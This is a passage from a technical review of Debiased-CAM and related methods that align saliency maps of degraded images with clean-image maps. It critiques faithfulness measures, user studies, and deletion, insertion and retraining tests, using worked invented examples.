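The gaps between networks were wider on NTCIR-12, a record of daily life from wearable cameras with labels such as "biking". If the ordinary network's correlation were 0.25 at some level of blur, a 44% gain would raise it to 0.36 and a 229% gain to 0.82. Zhang and colleagues repeated this study with three other convolutional designs, VGG16, ResNet50 and Xception, and debiasing improved both measures each time. The debiased versions of Inception v3, ResNet50 and Xception were about equally good at the task, but their map agreement differed more noticeably.

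Training was much less successful for captioning. The captioning network passes its image features to an LSTM, a recurrent network that writes the caption one word at a time. All the networks wrote poor captions at every blur level, and even the ordinary network's maps agreed little with its own clean-image maps after a blur of one pixel. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training signal for the map weakened as it passed back through the LSTM's many steps. The gain of up to 224% started from a very low base, and a rise of that size would take a correlation of 0.05 only to 0.16.

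The researchers changed the colour temperature of the NTCIR-12 photographs, making them more orange or more blue. This changed the maps less than blur did, and orange shifts had more effect than blue ones. Fine-tuning left task performance about the same but lowered map agreement below the ordinary network's. The debiased network improved on both measures, and its multi-level version also performed better on photographs with no colour shift.

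This is the clearest case in the five studies of maps changing while task performance stayed level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "significantly degraded explanation quality", but lower agreement with the reference maps does not prove that the fine-tuned network's maps were less faithful to it. The ordinary network also had an advantage because it had produced the reference maps. When a colour shift is mild, its map is compared with its own map of nearly the same picture.

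**Day and night.** TransAttr contains photographs taken from fixed positions at different times. Zhang and colleagues blended a daytime picture with a night-time picture of the same place:

$$I_{\text{biased}} = (1-\rho)\,I_{\text{day}} + \rho\,I_{\text{night}}$$

The networks had to assign labels such as "snowy" and "sunny". As ρ rose from 0 to 1, all the maps diverged from the daytime reference, and the debiased network's maps diverged least.

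The researchers also tried other distortions in pilot studies. Snow, fog and frost changed the maps moderately, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression changed them a little, and adjusting brightness or contrast hardly changed them. The researchers concluded that debiasing may be unnecessary for brightness and contrast adjustments.

### What the method takes for granted

Debiased-CAM needs a clean version of every training photograph. Zhang and colleagues had these because they started with clean photographs and added the distortion themselves. A developer who had only degraded pictures from a faulty camera would have no reference maps. The debiased network does not need clean versions after training, which suits one proposed use, a camera that blurs its pictures to protect people's privacy. But the studies did not test photographs blurred by camera movement or poor focus, and artificial blur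 may be easier to learn than real blur.

The method also assumes that the clean-image maps are correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking the maps before training. For their user studies, they chose photographs whose clean-image maps already marked the right object, and remarked that "debiasing towards untruthful CAMs is futile". Suppose the ordinary network recognises fish partly by the water behind them. Its clean-image map will mark the water, training will push the debiased network's map towards the water too, and map agreement will rise. Because any map can be used as the training target, the researchers warn that someone could use the same technique to make an unfair model look fair.

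Strong distortion may also remove the evidence that the clean-image map marks. At ρ = 1, the input in the lighting study is the night-time photograph. If the daytime map for "sunny" marks a bright wall, the night-time photograph may not show that the wall was sunlit. A debiased network might still match the map by learning where bright walls usually are. The match would then reflect a good guess about the daytime photograph, even though the night-time one gave the network little to use at that spot.

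Zhang and colleagues take the better predictions as a sign that the debiased network "sees through the bias", but they did not run controls to rule out other explanations. One control would be to train a network towards random maps or maps shuffled between photographs, as researchers have done for other kinds of map supervision. If shuffled maps improved the predictions just as much, the benefit could not come from learning where the object was. Shuffled maps would also provide a baseline for how well a network's maps agree with the references. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a map with a bright centre would match many references whatever the network used.

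Another useful control would train the debiased network on the ordinary network's class scores for the clean photographs, but not on the maps. A clean-image map contains some of the same information as the class score, because in many networks the score depends only on the sum of the map's cells before the ReLU. Part of the improvement in predictions may therefore come from copying how confident the ordinary network was.

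### Later methods that match maps

No independent replication of Debiased-CAM appears to have been published. But other researchers have trained networks to match maps between clean and distorted images, and some included comparisons that help separate the effect of matching the maps from the effect of using distorted images.

In *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization*, Cugu, Mancini and colleagues (2022) wanted networks trained on photographs to recognise the same kinds of object in paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on clean photographs and copies with one of 22 distortions, and added a loss that keeps the class activation maps for each photograph and its copy similar. Class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, take their weights directly from the final linear layer. The network being trained produces both maps, so neither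 is a fixed reference.

On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training on photographs gave an average accuracy of 33.3% on the other three styles. Training with the distortions but without the map-consistency loss raised it to 47.1%, and adding that loss raised it to 48.2%. The distortions accounted for almost 14 of the 15 points gained, and the remaining point was smaller than the spread in the results (1.7 points without the loss and 2.8 points with it).

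*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) describes the method closest to Debiased-CAM, though it does not cite that work. The method keeps the original network frozen as a source of clean-image maps and trains a copy to match those maps on both clean and distorted images. Zhang and colleagues also tried matching the copy's clean and distorted maps directly to each other, as Cugu and colleagues do, and found that this gave less robust networks. Training alternates between a phase that uses only the map loss and ordinary fine-tuning. The map phase leaves the final classification layer unchanged and covers the network's top few predicted classes, whereas Debiased-CAM covers only the true class.

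AR2 was tested on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of distortion to the small CIFAR-10 photographs. The measure was corruption error, a scaled error rate that can exceed 100% and is better when lower. The original network averaged 94.2%, fine-tuning alone 82.0% and AR2 30.4%. This looks like much stronger support for map supervision than the PACS result, but the fine-tuned baseline was weak. Its error on pictures with Gaussian noise was 166.0%, against 68.5% for AugMix, a data-augmentation method with no target for the map. AugMix averaged 42.5% over all the distortions, so AR2 beat it by about 12 points, compared with 52 for fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned baseline only left out the map phase, it also received half as many rounds of training as AR2.

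AR2's map loss probably trains the network to match the original network's class scores as well as the locations in its maps. As Zhang, Wang and Zhao write it, the loss applies to maps without a ReLU, and their ResNet networks average the feature maps before a single linear layer. If such a network matched the reference map exactly and its final layer were unchanged, it would also match the original network's class score. The large improvement could therefore come from the scores, the locations or both. They trained a separate network for each kind of distortion, and they showed the effect on the maps only in example pictures, without measuring how closely the maps agreed.

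*Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) makes the missing comparison, between matching scores alone and matching both scores and maps, on undistorted photographs. It studies knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger "teacher", and adds a training term that rewards the student for producing Grad-CAM maps similar to the teacher's. With 50 ImageNet pictures per class, adding this term raised the student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%. The gain was one point with 200 pictures per class, and there was none with the full training set. Map targets seem to help prediction most when training pictures are scarce, at least when the student is also trained on the teacher's probabilities.

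Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested the students' behaviour, not only their maps. In the training pictures, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. The teacher had already been trained to focus on the bird instead of the background. The test pictures reversed the backgrounds, so a student that relied on the background would choose the wrong label. Training students to match the teacher's maps raised accuracy from 20.5% to 32.2% for one student design and by 10 to 14 points for three others, so map matching changed what the students used. But random guessing between the two labels would score 50%, so the background still misled these students most of the time.

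### Vision transformers

The Debiased-CAM studies used only convolutional networks to process images. A vision transformer instead cuts a picture into square patches and, in its original design, lets every patch exchange information with every other. No one appears to have published a version of Debiased-CAM for transformers, but there is evidence on whether transformers' saliency maps drift when a picture degrades and whether training can move them towards a reference map.

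Noise can change a network's saliency maps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis from blood cell images, compared Grad-CAM maps for clean and noisy images across several networks, including a vision transformer. The correlation between the clean and noisy maps stayed above 90% under mild noise and fell as the noise grew, roughly in step with the networks' confidence. None of these networks was trained to match a target map, so the result describes only the problem that Debiased-CAM is meant to solve.

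Training can also move a transformer's map towards that of a convolutional network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did this with B-cos networks, in which each output is a weighted sum of the input pixels, and the weights, which depend on the picture, serve as the map. Matching the maps raised the transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 64.8% to 66.3%. As the picture was shifted, the transformer's maps had varied in a cycle of 16 pixels, the width of one patch, but after map matching they followed the convolutional network's cycle of 4 pixels. The transformer had therefore copied an effect of the convolutional network's design as well as its choice of image regions. The experiment used undistorted photographs, and the maps were not Grad-CAM maps.

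Grad-CAM may be a poor source of targets for transformers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, they arranged the patches' internal representations in a grid and treated the grid as feature maps. In transformers where all patches interact, the resulting maps were sensitive to small changes in the picture, so a slightly different clean photograph could produce a noticeably different training target. Attention rollout, which traces how information passes between patches from layer to layer, gave consistently stable maps in the same benchmark but located objects poorly.

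## What does a match with a reference map show?

Zhang and colleagues counted a debiased network's map as faithful if it closely matched the clean-image map. But what a match shows depends on where the reference map comes from and how researchers measure similarity.

### Three references

Suppose a debiased network produces a saliency map for a blurred photograph of an angler holding a fish. Researchers can compare that map with the clean-image map, the degraded-image map, or regions people have chosen.

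The clean-image map comes from a different network and a different version of the picture. If the two maps match, training has made up for at least the blur's effect on the map. A mismatch may come from the network, the picture or both.

The degraded-image map comes from a different network but the same blurred photograph. A closer match means that debiasing training changed the map less, but it doesn't show whether the new map is faithful.

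Some reference maps come from people rather than from a network. Annotators may outline the object or mark the parts they would use to recognise it, usually while looking at the sharp photograph and its label. A saliency map's match with their choices measures its plausibility.

### Three measures

The Pearson correlation, which Zhang and colleagues use, compares how far each cell lies above or below its own map's average. For maps P and Q with averages P̄ and Q̄, it is

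$$r = \frac{\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)(Q_i-\bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (Q_i-\bar Q)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and two maps that rise and fall together in exact proportion score 1.

Take an invented example with four cells, which cover the fish's head, its tail, the water and the angler. The clean-image map is (4, 2, 1, 1), the debiased map is (3, 2, 1, 2) and the degraded-image map is (1, 1, 2, 4). Each has an average of 2. Subtracting it leaves (2, 0, −1, −1) for the clean-image map, (1, 0, −1, 0) for the debiased map and (−1, −1, 0, 2) for the degraded-image map. The correlations with the clean-image map are then

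$$r_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{2+0+1+0}{\sqrt{6}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.87, \qquad r_{\text{degraded}} = \frac{-2+0+0-2}{\sqrt{6}\,\sqrt{6}} \approx -0.67$$

Structural similarity also takes account of how strong the maps are. It multiplies a term that compares the averages by a term that compares the variation around them:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\bar P\bar Q + c_1}{\bar P^2+\bar Q^2 + c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{PQ}+c_2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2+c_2}$$

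Here σ² is the variance of a map, σ_PQ is the covariance of the two maps, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Software usually computes this in a small window that slides over the picture, then averages the results.

Intersection over union measures how much two regions overlap. Researchers choose a threshold, keep the cells in each map that reach it, and divide the number of cells kept in both maps by the number kept in at least one. They often use this measure when the reference is an outline drawn by a person, which has no scores inside it.

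The table compares both maps with the clean-image map. The structural similarity calculation uses the four cells as one window, with the constants set to zero.

| Map | Correlation | Structural similarity | Intersection over union, cells of 2 or more | Intersection over union, cells of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Degraded-image | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0 | 0 |

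The debiased map scores better on all the measures. But under intersection over union with a threshold of 3, it matches the clean-image map perfectly, even though it gives the angler twice the score. This is because thresholding ignores how far each cell is above or below the threshold.

Correlation does not depend on the overall strength of a map. The map (2.2, 2.0, 1.9, 1.9) is almost flat, but its correlation with the clean-image map is exactly 1. Structural similarity does depend on strength, so doubling every value in the clean-image map leaves its correlation with the original at 1 but lowers the structural similarity to 0.64.

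As Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) point out in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, correlation also doesn't show whether a map misses a region or adds one. They use "saliency" in a different sense, for maps that predict where people look in a picture, but the arithmetic is the same. If the reference is (1, 1, 0, 0), a map that misses the tail, (1, 0, 0, 0), and a map that adds the water, (1, 1, 1, 0), both have a correlation of 0.58 with it. To someone checking a network for shortcuts, an extra region can matter far more than a missing one.

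Correlation also ignores distance. A hot spot just beside its place in the reference map can score the same as one in the opposite corner. Intersection over union has the same problem, as does structural similarity when a hot spot is displaced by more than the size of the comparison window. Structural similarity also counts a window that is blank in both maps as a perfect match, so large empty backgrounds raise the average. Bylinskii and colleagues describe an alternative, the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one map's total value would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other map.

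A map may correlate moderately with a reference map even if it ignores the picture. Bylinskii and colleagues compared several simple maps with the places where 39 people looked in each of 300 photographs. A bright blob in the centre had an average correlation of 0.38, and a map from a different photograph averaged 0.20. A single person's gaze averaged only 0.53. These figures can't serve as a baseline for Debiased-CAM, because Grad-CAM maps might be more or less concentrated in the centre than people's gazes are.

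### What the match leaves out

None of these measures involves the network. Someone could draw the debiased map by hand and get the same 0.87.

Suppose that removing the four cells in turn lowers the debiased network's class score by 3, 2, 1 and 2 points. The debiased map (3, 2, 1, 2) equals these drops exactly, so it is faithful. Now suppose the drops are instead 1, 1, 2 and 4 points, so the network depends mostly on the angler. The correlation between the map and the drops is then −0.29. The match with the clean-image map is 0.87 in both cases.

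### Faithful to the scene or to the model?

The baseline networks' maps drift away from the clean-image maps, and Zhang and colleagues write that "these truly reflect the model reasoning". By that description the drifting maps are faithful to the model, yet they score lowest in the study on the correlation the paper calls "CAM Faithfulness".

The two statements are compatible if "faithful" means faithful to something other than the model. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues describe maps of distorted pictures as "less faithful to the original scenes". If the label refers to the fish, a map that marks the fish is faithful to the scene, whether or not the network needed the fish.

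In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw a similar distinction for Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among its inputs. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input. One version of Shapley values gave it no credit, which is true to the model. Another version gave it some because it is correlated with the inputs, and that is true to the data.

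Each version was better for one purpose. Chen and colleagues built a model of loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants change the features that ranked highest. The applicants' predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that was true to the model, since changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change its prediction. In a simulation of drug response, the ranking that was true to the data found more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined the outcome. Chen and colleagues conclude that most explanations of AI should be true to the model, because their purpose is usually to explain the model.

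The same choice of purpose arises with clean-image maps, although they are not Shapley values and don't measure correlations in the data. The user of a blurred camera may want a map to show where the fish is. A developer who needs to know whether the camera would still recognise the fish without the angler wants a map that is true to the model.

### The case for the clean-image map

Zhang and colleagues want models to be right for the right reasons, and for a picture labelled "fish" the right reason is the fish. They use the clean-image map as the reference because it specifies that reason without anyone having to outline thousands of objects by hand.

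They also want maps that people can use. A user who checks the label "fish" and finds the angler highlighted may reject a correct prediction. They therefore set out to change the model until it can give a map that is both accurate and acceptable.

Their third reason is that the predictions improved along with the maps. There would be less reason to expect this if the match were purely cosmetic. They conclude that the distorted pictures still held enough information for the network to recover the locations marked in the clean-image maps, and that these locations were highly relevant to the task.

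The reasons support the training goal better than they support the name of the measure. The network may not use the fish even if it should. It may also infer where an object is from what surrounds it. One participant in the user studies reasoned similarly about a blurred picture, writing that the highlighted region was "the exact spot where someone would hold a french horn".

Even if Grad-CAM maps can be trusted for the baseline networks, they may not be trustworthy for the debiased network, because only that network was trained to produce a particular Grad-CAM map. Zhang and colleagues could reply that the debiased map deserves the same trust because it is also a Grad-CAM map, computed from the debiased network, but that reply would not address the difference in training.

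### Can different evidence be the right evidence?

The main objection to the clean-image standard is that a different network, given a different picture, may perform better by using different features. Blur destroys fine detail such as scales and fins, but it does much less damage to large shapes, like a person standing by a lake with both arms out.

People rely on surroundings in this way. According to *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language*, a review of brain research, people can readily recognise some objects in a scene that they could not recognise if the objects were shown alone.

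Networks can also benefit from scene context. Joshi, Haney and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring*, combined two feature extractors of the same design, one trained on ImageNet to recognise objects and the other trained on a collection of scenes to recognise places. They trained classifiers on one or both sets of features, using 7,500 photographs of 24 kinds of object, and then blurred the test pictures. When they blurred only the object, the object features shifted as a group while the scene features barely moved. The combined classifier was more accurate than the object classifier at almost every strength of blur. It also did better when they blurred the whole picture, especially if the classes came from distinct settings, such as dogs, aeroplanes and toilets.

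Some of that gain may have come from the combined classifier's two extra convolutional layers, which Joshi and colleagues trained for the task. They trained only the final layer of the single classifiers. Still, the gain was larger for classes with distinct settings, as one would expect if the scene supplied useful evidence. In that case, a clean-image map that marked only the object would be a poor standard for judging the classifier's maps of blurred pictures.

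The objection has limits, because blurred objects often remain more informative than their surroundings. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) tested people and a network called CATNet on pictures in which either the object or its surroundings were blurred. Surroundings helped recognition even when they were quite blurred. But for the two larger of three object sizes, blurring the object reduced accuracy more than blurring the surroundings by the same amount, for both people and CATNet, although it affected far fewer pixels. A debiased network could therefore still use the fish, and a match with the clean-image map may reflect that.

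Two networks may also differ on the very same picture. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks of one design repeatedly and changed only details such as the random seed or the order of the training pictures. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation had come from. If M is that classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the two networks is

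$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

Consistency is 100% for a classifier that can only guess, since its accuracy is 0.5, and zero for one that is always right.

For four small convolutional networks that read handwritten digits with almost equal accuracy, the classifier identified which network a map came from more than 97% of the time, so the consistency was about 5%. Across the study, consistency averaged about 33% for neural networks and 94% for support vector machines, an older kind of model whose training involves much less randomness. The measure is strict, since a classifier may separate two sets of maps by a faint but regular difference that no user would notice. Watson and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and a method based on Shapley values, but not Grad-CAM.

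Evidence on Grad-CAM is somewhat more reassuring. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compared maps from two independently trained Inception v3 networks, the design also used in the Debiased-CAM studies. The maps differed considerably for every saliency method tested. Grad-CAM produced the most similar maps of any method when the paper compared Inception v3 with a different design.

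These results suggest a baseline that Zhang and colleagues do not report, which is how closely the maps of two ordinary networks trained from different seeds correlate on sharp photographs. If that correlation were 0.7, there would be no reason to want a higher one for the debiased network. A correlation of 0.95 would mean that training had copied peculiarities of one network's maps along with the location of the fish.

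Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, explains why disagreement between networks is not always a fault. An explanation may aim to reveal a real pattern in the world that the model has picked up, in which case agreement between several good models is valuable evidence because they are unlikely to share the same mistake. It may instead aim to describe one model's workings, and models with different mechanisms should then have different explanations. Hancox-Li cites an analysis of data on reoffending in which many models were almost equally accurate, but the less importance a model gave to race, the more it gave to criminal history. A map from one such model would be a misleading reference for another.

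### When the clean-image map is a fair standard

Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that each proxy has its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness. A match with the clean-image map is a reasonable proxy when its assumptions hold.

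Jacovi and Goldberg describe, without endorsing, two assumptions that earlier work used to decide when explanations should agree. The first is that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. The second is that one model reasons alike on two similar inputs if and only if it makes similar decisions about them. Comparing a debiased map with a clean-image map requires something like both assumptions, because the maps come from different networks and different images.

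The assumptions may be acceptable under mild distortion. A photograph that is slightly too bright still contains all the evidence, and an ordinary network and a debiased one may give it nearly identical class scores. A large difference between their maps would then need explaining. The assumptions fail under heavy blur. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the ordinary network correctly labels the sharp photograph "fish" but labels the most blurred version "dog".

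Because of the second assumption, a cleaner test would compare the multi-level debiased network's map for a blurred photograph with its own map for the sharp one. The network can take both, so only the picture would differ. If the maps matched closely and the class scores were similar, that would be evidence that the network treats the two pictures alike, although both maps could still share the same error.

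The reference map also has to show correctly what the ordinary network uses. If the network's clean-image map marks the fish while the network depends on the water, a map that matches it perfectly repeats the error. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the clean-image maps by eye, which can establish that they mark the expected object but not that the ordinary network used it.

Developers may also adopt the clean-image map as a requirement. A hospital might require a fracture detector to base its reading of a dark X-ray on the bone, even if the outline of the cast could make the model somewhat more accurate. A poor match would then be a reason to check whether the detector violates that requirement, but a good match would not be enough for approval, because the detector's map may not show what it depends on.

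### What people made of the maps

Zhang and colleagues ran two online user studies in which people compared the maps with their own view of the picture. Participants learned about an imaginary smart camera that blurs its photographs for privacy, labels them and displays a heat map. They saw ten photographs, one from each class in ImageNette, which were unblurred, weakly blurred (a width of 16 pixels) or strongly blurred (32 pixels). The debiased maps came from the multi-level network with map supervision.

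The first study, on truthfulness, analysed responses from 32 participants. Each participant saw the sharp photograph with its label and selected the most important parts on a five-by-five grid. They had not yet seen any maps, so they could not copy them. The next page showed the photograph at a randomly chosen level of blur, along with a clean-image map, a debiased map and a degraded-image map in random order. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each map represented the label.

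Zhang and colleagues averaged each map over the same grid and correlated it with the participant's selection. On blurred photographs, the correlation was 69.4–79.0% as high for debiased maps as for clean-image maps, and 21.3–43.7% as high for degraded-image maps. For example, if clean-image maps had a correlation of 0.6, the correlation would be about 0.42 to 0.47 for debiased maps and about 0.13 to 0.26 for degraded-image maps.

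The ratings followed the same order. Clean-image maps averaged 7.83, debiased maps between 6.00 and 7.21 depending on the blur, and degraded-image maps between 3.05 and 4.98. In their comments, participants judged the maps on plausibility, by whether they covered the object, had the right shape and left out the surroundings. One complained that two maps of a garbage truck were "too wide".

**Helpfulness.** The second study analysed responses from 155 new participants, who each judged seven of the ten photographs. This time they saw the blurred version first, with a label and a single map, and divided 100% among the possible labels according to what they thought the picture showed. They rated the map, then saw the sharp photograph and rated the map again.

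| | Degraded-image map | Debiased map |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error, weak blur | 18.2% | 9.5% |
| Confidence in the correct label, weak blur | 75.4% | 82.8% |
| Truthfulness rating (1 to 10), weak blur | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Helpfulness rating (−3 to 3), weak blur | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| Truthfulness rating, strong blur | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Helpfulness rating, strong blur | −0.49 | 0.60 |

Without blur, participants labelled 99.0% of the photographs correctly, so the maps could barely improve accuracy. Under strong blur, they labelled 79.9% correctly, and the kind of map made no clear difference, although they still rated the debiased maps as more helpful. Labelling seemed to improve only under weak blur.

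The evidence for that improvement is weak. Zhang and colleagues made many comparisons, so they counted a difference as significant only if p was below .001. The effects of map type on correct labelling (p = .0428) and on confidence (p = .0484) did not meet that threshold. There was also no significant interaction between map type and blur to suggest that the maps helped under weak blur in particular. The effects on ratings of truthfulness and helpfulness were significant, with p values below .0001.

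The halved error rate is also based on few trials. The study had 1,085 trials across nine combinations of map and blur, or about 120 for each, so error rates of 18.2% and 9.5% correspond to about 22 and 11 wrong answers. If the trials were independent, the gap would be about 1.9 times its standard error. Debiased maps may well help people label slightly blurred pictures, but the study establishes only that people preferred them.

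Even a well-established improvement in labelling would not mean the maps are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these explanations because they would learn to distrust predictions when punctuation is highlighted, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning.

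The second round of ratings shows that participants' judgements depended on how clearly they could see the photograph. They rated clean-image maps 7.7 for truthfulness on average when they could see the photograph only at its assigned level of blur, and 8.3 once they had seen the sharp version, although the maps and the network had not changed. One participant said a clean-image map focused on the wrong thing, but withdrew the complaint on discovering that the picture showed a dog. Another found a degraded-image map helpful until they saw the sharp photograph and judged the map to be "in the wrong spot".

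Zhang and colleagues picked ten photographs that would give clear contrasts. The clean-image map had to represent the label well, the degraded-image map under strong blur had to be visibly wrong, and the debiased map had to fall roughly between the two. A pilot study confirmed these choices. This selection suits an experiment on whether people notice the difference between good and bad maps, but it also set the order of the results in advance. The figures of 69.4–79.0% and 21.3–43.7% describe these ten photographs, and the gap could be smaller in an ordinary collection. The degraded-image maps also agreed slightly less with the clean-image maps than they had in the simulation study, because the researchers wanted to represent worse cases.

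Every map in the studies was for the correct label, even where blur might have led the network to predict something else. If the network labelled a blurred fish "dog", participants would still have seen its map for "fish". Such a map can show the evidence for a class the network rejected, but it doesn't explain the prediction. Zhang and colleagues state that they were not investigating the use of maps to find a model's errors. The studies therefore don't show whether a debiased map would help someone catch a wrong label or make that label more convincing by highlighting a sensible part of the picture.

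## Which tests check a map against the model that produced it?

Researchers can test a map without any reference by changing the picture, the training data or the network's weights and checking whether the result fits the map.

The simplest experiment hides one part of the picture at a time. Take the invented example with four cells, which cover the fish's head, its tail, the water and the angler. The debiased map was (3, 2, 1, 2), and its correlation with the clean-image map was 0.87. Suppose that hiding each cell in turn lowers the debiased network's score for "fish", measured as a probability, by 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. The average drop is 0.15, and subtracting it leaves (−0.10, −0.10, −0.05, 0.25). The correlation between the map and the drops is then

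$$r = \frac{-0.10+0+0.05+0}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{0.085}} \approx -0.12$$

The network depends mostly on the angler, but the map gives the angler no more weight than the tail. The degraded-image map, (1, 1, 2, 4), has a correlation of 0.98 with the same drops. In this example, the degraded-image map describes the debiased network far better than the network's own map does, even though debiasing was supposed to replace it. Both the drops and the maps are invented, so they are not evidence about real networks.

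### Deletion and insertion

Hiding parts one at a time takes too long for thousands of pixels, so most researchers remove them cumulatively. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe the two standard versions. In the deletion test, they replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour, record the probability of the predicted class, and continue down the ranking until they have replaced every pixel. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability drops early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

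Suppose the debiased network starts with a probability of 0.70 for "fish", and the four drops add up. Removing the cells in order of their true effect gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and an area of 0.26. A random order gives an average area of 0.40. The debiased map ranks the head first and the water last, with the tail and the angler tied. The area is 0.46 if the tail goes before the angler and 0.38 if the angler goes first, so the map does about as well as chance.

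A debiased map passes the deletion test if removing pixels in the order it ranks them lowers the network's score faster than removing them in random order. Passing is evidence that this network needs the highlighted pixels, which a match with the clean-image map cannot provide. Failure is harder to interpret. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant disease classification, reports deletion scores (lower is better) of 0.356 and 0.340 for maps from Grad-CAM and a variant of it, against 0.225 for random removal. The paper attributes this to leaves that fill most of the frame and show signs of disease all over, so that removing one compact region leaves plenty of evidence. The maps did better than the random control on the insertion test.

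Deletion and insertion tests often disagree. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes this to their starting points. Deletion starts with the real photograph and favours sharp maps, whereas insertion starts with an arbitrary blank image and favours maps that spread over secondary evidence. In *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), Integrated Gradients ranked first of six methods under deletion and last under insertion for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM, which the researchers applied to the first convolutional layer instead of the last, ranked last under deletion and first under insertion. If debiasing training makes maps more compact, it could therefore improve one score and worsen the other without changing how faithful the maps are.

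### Pictures the network never learned to handle

The main flaw of the deletion test is that ordinary training data contain no photographs full of grey patches, so the model's score may fall even if the missing pixels did not matter.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the first network's drop in accuracy came largely from the unfamiliar input.

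Masking part of an image can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region restored to a plain canvas for a balloon. They use a blurred canvas for insertion because it has fewer sharp edges. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 saliency methods by deletion on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking changed considerably with the filling that replaced the deleted pixels, such as noise, constant colours or shuffled pixels. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills with the dataset's average colour, partly to avoid black, which Integrated Gradients often uses as its own baseline.

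Debiasing training changes which images are unfamiliar to a model, so it can change these scores by itself. In an insertion test that starts from a blurred image and restores its pixels, an ordinary network's probability for "fish" might rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A network trained on blurred photographs might start at 0.7. If its probability never falls as the pixels return, every saliency map for that network scores at least 0.7, even a random one.

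Training can also change how confident a network is without changing what it uses. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and the gap between their raw scores goes from 4 to 2 to 0 as the two halves of a picture are removed in turn. The probability of the first class goes from 0.98 to 0.88 to 0.50, and the deletion score is 0.81. If training halves both raw scores, the probabilities become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and the deletion score improves to 0.71, although the network still responds to the same pixels in the same proportions. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) concludes for this reason that cumulative deletion is poorly suited to comparing different networks.

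Nielsen and colleagues tested one such change in training by comparing the ordinary network with one of the same design trained on noisy pictures. Under deletion, guided backpropagation rose from fourth place on the ordinary network to first on the noise-trained one, while plain gradients fell from fifth to last. They divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy when pixels were removed at random. This corrects for differences in overall sensitivity to missing pixels, but not for a network that handles scattered holes differently from compact ones.

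They also proposed a test that leaves no holes in the picture. It repeatedly adds a tenth of the map's values to the picture and tracks the fall in accuracy. Across four datasets and six saliency methods, robust networks did not consistently have more faithful maps, although earlier work had found their maps more plausible. The test may favour gradient maps, because adding one to a picture resembles a step in an adversarial attack. It could also make a faithful map look poor if the network was trained to withstand small changes.

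### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate missing information from unfamiliar holes. It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures, and repeat for other percentages.

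The new networks are trained on pictures with pixels removed, so such pictures are no longer unfamiliar input. A large fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels held information the rest of the picture could not replace. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with random removal and with a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. They trained five networks for each condition. Removing pixels ranked by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random.

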